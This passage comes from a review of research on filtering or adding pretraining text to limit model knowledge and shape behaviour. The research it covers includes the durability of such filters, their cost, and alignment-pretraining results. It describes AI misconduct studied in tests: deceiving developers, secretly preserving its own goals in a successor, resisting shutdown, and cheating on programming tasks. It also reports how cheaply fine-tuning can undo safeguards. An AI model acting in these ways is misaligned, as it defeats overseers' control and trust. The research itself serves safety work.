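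Further training on data that a filter allows can also restore part of a lost ability. Maiwald and colleagues further trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its score for predicting viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training improved the unfiltered model too, so the filtered one remained well behind. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore their language models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

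### Training against the missing topic

Filtering withholds text on a topic but does nothing else to keep a model from learning it. In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi tried to make relearning harder by suppressing medical knowledge throughout pretraining. They removed the fifth of the corpus most related to medicine and trained on the rest. At regular intervals, they also used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

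They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They compared suppression with filtering alone and with unlearning, which is meant to erase a topic after pretraining. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression | Suppression compared with filtering alone |
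|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

The largest suppressed model predicted ordinary text almost as well as the unfiltered one, though it lost somewhat more knowledge of biology than under filtering alone. The advantage of suppression grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.01% of the tokens the model saw in pretraining, and training on that many would cost about four cents at the prices in the protein study.

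The results also show that a low score before retraining is a poor guide to durability. At the largest model size, unlearning produced a higher loss on medical questions than suppression did, but undoing it took only a fourteenth as many tokens as undoing suppression. The benefit of suppression also depends on what it is compared with. On medical questions, its advantage over token filtering had disappeared after retraining on about 16 million tokens of medical papers.

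### Comparing measures of durability

O'Brien and colleagues reported that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, far more than earlier safeguards did. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that filtering was not durable in their protein models. The table shows that these findings conflict much less than they seem to. Its computing figures for the language models use a standard approximation, 6 × parameters × tokens.

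| Study | Model and missing topic | Further training | Computing | Approximate cost | Measure of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, dangerous biology | 305 million tokens | 13 exaFLOPs | $50 | Benchmark questions |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, viral proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs | $47 to $79 | Predicting hidden amino acids |
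| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 1.03 billion parameters, medicine | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0006 exaFLOPs | Under 1 cent | Predicting medical papers |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1.03 billion parameters, medicine | 2.09 million tokens | 0.013 exaFLOPs | 4 cents | Predicting medical papers |

The first two studies used similar amounts of computing. Step counts are hard to compare across studies, because each step in the protein study covered almost nine times as many tokens. The filter was durable compared with safeguards that fail within a few hundred steps, but many people could afford to undo it. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a run of ten thousand steps costs about $50.

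The much smaller numbers for medicine probably have more to do with how recovery was measured. A hundred thousand tokens is about 75,000 words, too few to cover much of medicine. The unfiltered model in that comparison had learned from web pages, with no special training on medical papers. A filtered model could therefore catch up partly by learning how such papers are written, without learning all the facts it had missed. Benchmark questions test particular facts, so performance on them may take longer to recover.

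The protein study has better evidence that the missing ability really came back. Its retrained models also regained accuracy in predicting the effects of mutations. When the researchers gave the largest retrained and unfiltered models the same training on laboratory measurements, the two models' scores on new viral tests differed by only 0.001.

For Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens of medical text as undoing unlearning, while undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. Unlike the 7,000-fold slowdown, these ratios measure relearning. But they don't show whether relearning takes a lot of text, because the amount needed to undo unlearning could be small.

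Measuring retraining as a share of pretraining can also mislead. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as models grew, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose. Part of the reason may be that Rathi and Radford pretrained larger models on more data, which makes the same amount of retraining a smaller share. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same amount of data.

Even a consistent measure wouldn't provide a guarantee. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that excluding data doesn't by itself determine how fast a model can learn it later.

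All these costs leave out the work of finding suitable data and the skill needed to use it. Most of the data for viral proteins is already public, but where the withheld material is rare or restricted, obtaining it could be much harder than paying for the computing. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the data or the models as well as filtering. They found that models mostly needed examples from the missing family, which supports this suggestion because related public data would be a poor substitute.

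## Can leaving text out change how a model tends to behave?

Filters for dangerous biology are meant to limit what a model knows, and therefore what it can do. Developers also care about a model's tendencies, meaning what it does when it could do several things. For example, a model may know how to deceive a user and still almost never do it.

Removing text affects a model's tendencies differently from its knowledge. If a filter removes every document that contains a dangerous recipe, the model will probably get the recipe wrong, as the developer intended. But if a filter removes every passage in which an AI system faces being shut down, and a user then describes that situation, the model still has to respond. It will draw on related text, such as stories about people facing dismissal or death, who often resist.

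As an invented example, suppose 100 passages in a corpus describe an AI system facing shutdown, and the system resists in 45 of them. A model that copied those frequencies would resist 45% of the time. Adding 400 passages in which the system accepts shutdown would lower this to 45 in 500, or 9%. Deleting all 100 passages instead would make the rate depend on the rest of its training text.

The simulated robots that learned safe behaviour from logs with a positive data bias could steer away from situations missing from those logs, but a language model can't avoid a situation that a user types into the prompt.

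### Removing and adding text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. They focused on misaligned actions, such as deceiving developers or seeking power against their wishes.

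For one model, the researchers used a keyword filter to remove text about AI. The filter dropped any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "Skynet", or that mentioned an intelligent machine or similar being along with a negative word such as "kills" or "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the web text, which the researchers replaced by repeating other documents. The filter also removed neutral and favourable text, including a news report about a university discussion of military ethics.

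Two other models trained on the unfiltered corpus plus articles, stories and lecture transcripts written by language models. These additions made up about 1% of the tokens. AI systems chose misaligned actions in one set of the added documents and behaved well when facing similar choices in the other.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The researchers drew 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the added documents covered the same scenarios as these questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and none of the added documents were written to match them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

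| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Examples of good conduct added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Text about AI removed, good examples added | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Removing 9.3% of the web text lowered the misalignment rate on the article questions by 14 percentage points, while adding about 1% of new text with good examples lowered it by 36 points. Once those examples were in the corpus, filtering made only a small further difference.

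This comparison favours the added examples in two ways. First, the researchers had about 2,800 documents of good conduct written for each article question, so the model's training closely matched the test. The textbook questions are a fairer check, but they cover many of the same risks. Second, the filter removed both good and bad examples. A filter that removed only stories of misaligned AI might do better, though it would be harder to build.

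The starting rate of 45% is also close to the 50% that guessing would give. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to pick whichever option came first. Because the researchers asked every question in both orders, a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. Some of the improvement from filtering may therefore come from a weaker tendency to pick the first option.

On a personality test, the filtered model's answers were closer to chance than the unfiltered model's, which made it look worse on traits such as manipulativeness. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had learned little about how an AI system should behave. If so, filtering mostly made the model's behaviour less determined by its training, and whether that looked like an improvement depended on the test.

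### What survived post-training

The researchers then gave all the models the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. The last column of the table shows the results when the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. About two-thirds of the advantage from the good examples remained, compared with about two-fifths of the advantage from filtering.

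The model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI ended up with a lower rate than the unfiltered model, 21% against 34%. Behaviour that the model already represented clearly may have been easier to train away. But when the researchers added such stories only near the end of pretraining, the rate after post-training was 42% to 43%, so adding bad examples is not a safe strategy.

Good examples worked well even when they were added late. A model that saw them only in its last billion tokens of pretraining, with a tenth as much added text, also ended at 9%. The type of example mattered more, as public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion had much less effect than documents about the high-stakes choices in the test.

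The added examples lowered scores by 2 to 4 points on average across seven tests of general ability. The improved tendencies persisted through further training on harmless material, mostly programming and multiple-choice questions. But after fine-tuning on dangerous medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all four main models still gave broadly misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

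### Toxic text

Developers have removed insulting, threatening and obscene text from training corpora for years, so there is more evidence about this kind of filter. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. For some models, they removed documents that an automatic classifier scored above a toxicity cutoff, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

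The researchers gave the models prompts designed to draw out abuse and measured how often the replies were toxic. They also fine-tuned each model to recognize toxic text and tested it on new examples. Models trained on filtered text gave toxic replies less often but were worse at recognizing toxic text, even after the fine-tuning. The strictest of the main filters kept 76% of the text and lowered average performance on question-answering tests by 2.7%.

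Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, examined what happens when developers then try to make a model less toxic. They trained models with about a billion parameters on the same 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' replies to one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

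| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on clean text was less toxic than the model also trained on 4chan before any treatment, but more toxic after each treatment. The advantage of adding 4chan text was small with ordinary fine-tuning but large with steering, which pushes the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity as it generates text.

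Steering works best if the model represents toxicity separately from other concepts, because pushing a model away from a poorly separated concept is likely to disturb other abilities too. In an experiment with a tiny network, a rare pattern in the training data shared its internal representation with unrelated patterns, and this overlap fell sharply when the pattern became more common. When steering worsened the prediction of ordinary text by about the same amount in both models, it reduced toxicity to 8.2 in the model trained on 4chan data and to 19.8 in the one that wasn't.

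Toxicity after steering began to rise again once toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data. The best share could easily differ for a larger model or a source less extreme than 4chan.

Toxicity filters can also remove more text about some groups of people than others. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) applied seven filters to web pages that mentioned identifiable people. One widely used list of offensive words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. One toxicity classifier showed almost no difference, so the size of the gap depends on the filter.

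### Rewriting unsafe text instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep a difficult subject in the corpus but change how the text presents it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Safety Pretraining* with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for safety, then compared a model trained on all the pages with one trained only on the safest.

Both models then learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, after which nearly all harmful requests failed. The difference appeared after the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which weakened their refusals. Harmful requests then succeeded 38.8% of the time with the model trained on everything and 43.8% of the time with the model trained on only the safest pages.

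Maini and colleagues next added new text based on the unsafe pages, one kind at a time:

- Rewritten versions that explained the context and the risks lowered the success rate to 33.6%. One turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a parent's explanation of racism to a child.
- Conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request lowered it to 25.1%.
- Educational articles about why such requests are harmful lowered it to 20.0%.

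Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on safe pages did worse because it had never seen unsafe material and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. It had also read a narrower range of text, which may explain part of the difference. The later improvements are easier to interpret, because the added text demonstrated the behaviour the test measured.

The best time to add such text isn't settled. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that starting in the middle of pretraining gave the safest models under ordinary use. Starting at the beginning was best when the model also used a procedure to avoid unsafe continuations as it wrote.

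### Why filtered medical text gave the opposite result

These findings seem to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which removing medical words made it easier to teach a model to refuse health questions. Rathi and Radford argue that the tasks differ because the earlier model only had to notice unfamiliar words.

Toxic text mostly uses common words. Every word in "People like you should go back where you came from" would still appear in filtered data, and whether the sentence is toxic depends on who says it to whom. A model needs examples to learn to tell toxic uses from harmless ones.

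Misaligned conduct is probably more like toxicity than medicine. A corpus with no stories about dishonest AI still contains many about dishonest people, so the model learns what lying is and how people do it. Filtering can remove the association between AI and lying, but it would have to remove much of history and literature to make lying itself unfamiliar.

### From test answers to conduct

The questions that Tice and colleagues used usually make it obvious which answer a developer would prefer. They checked this with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, which chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the questions distinguish good intentions from bad ones. It also means that a model can get a perfect score by recognizing the expected answer, regardless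 of what it would do during a long task with real tools.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same kinds of added documents on a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on roughly 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason, using mathematics and programming problems but no safety training.

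On the multiple-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In most of the chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more prominent, however the AI in them behaved. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as programming tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

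A model's stated values can also stay the same while its behaviour changes. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the cheapest crew was also the one to pick under the charter.

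When the charter later conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the decisions, or 2%, replaced by ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, both models described and endorsed the charter about equally often, so an interviewer would have had little chance of telling them apart.

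The same study tested how well descriptions can fill a gap in demonstrations. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Training the model on documents about the charter beforehand raised its compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules in general terms instead of giving worked examples. Most of these results come from a single training run in one artificial task, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

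Adding text can change how models act in some agentic tests. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles they were meant to follow, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. They report that this substantially reduced misaligned actions by agents, and that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which principles their documents discussed. These results may differ from OpenAI's partly because OpenAI's documents were mostly stories about what some AI system had done. All three studies added text, so they don't show whether removing it would change what an agent does.
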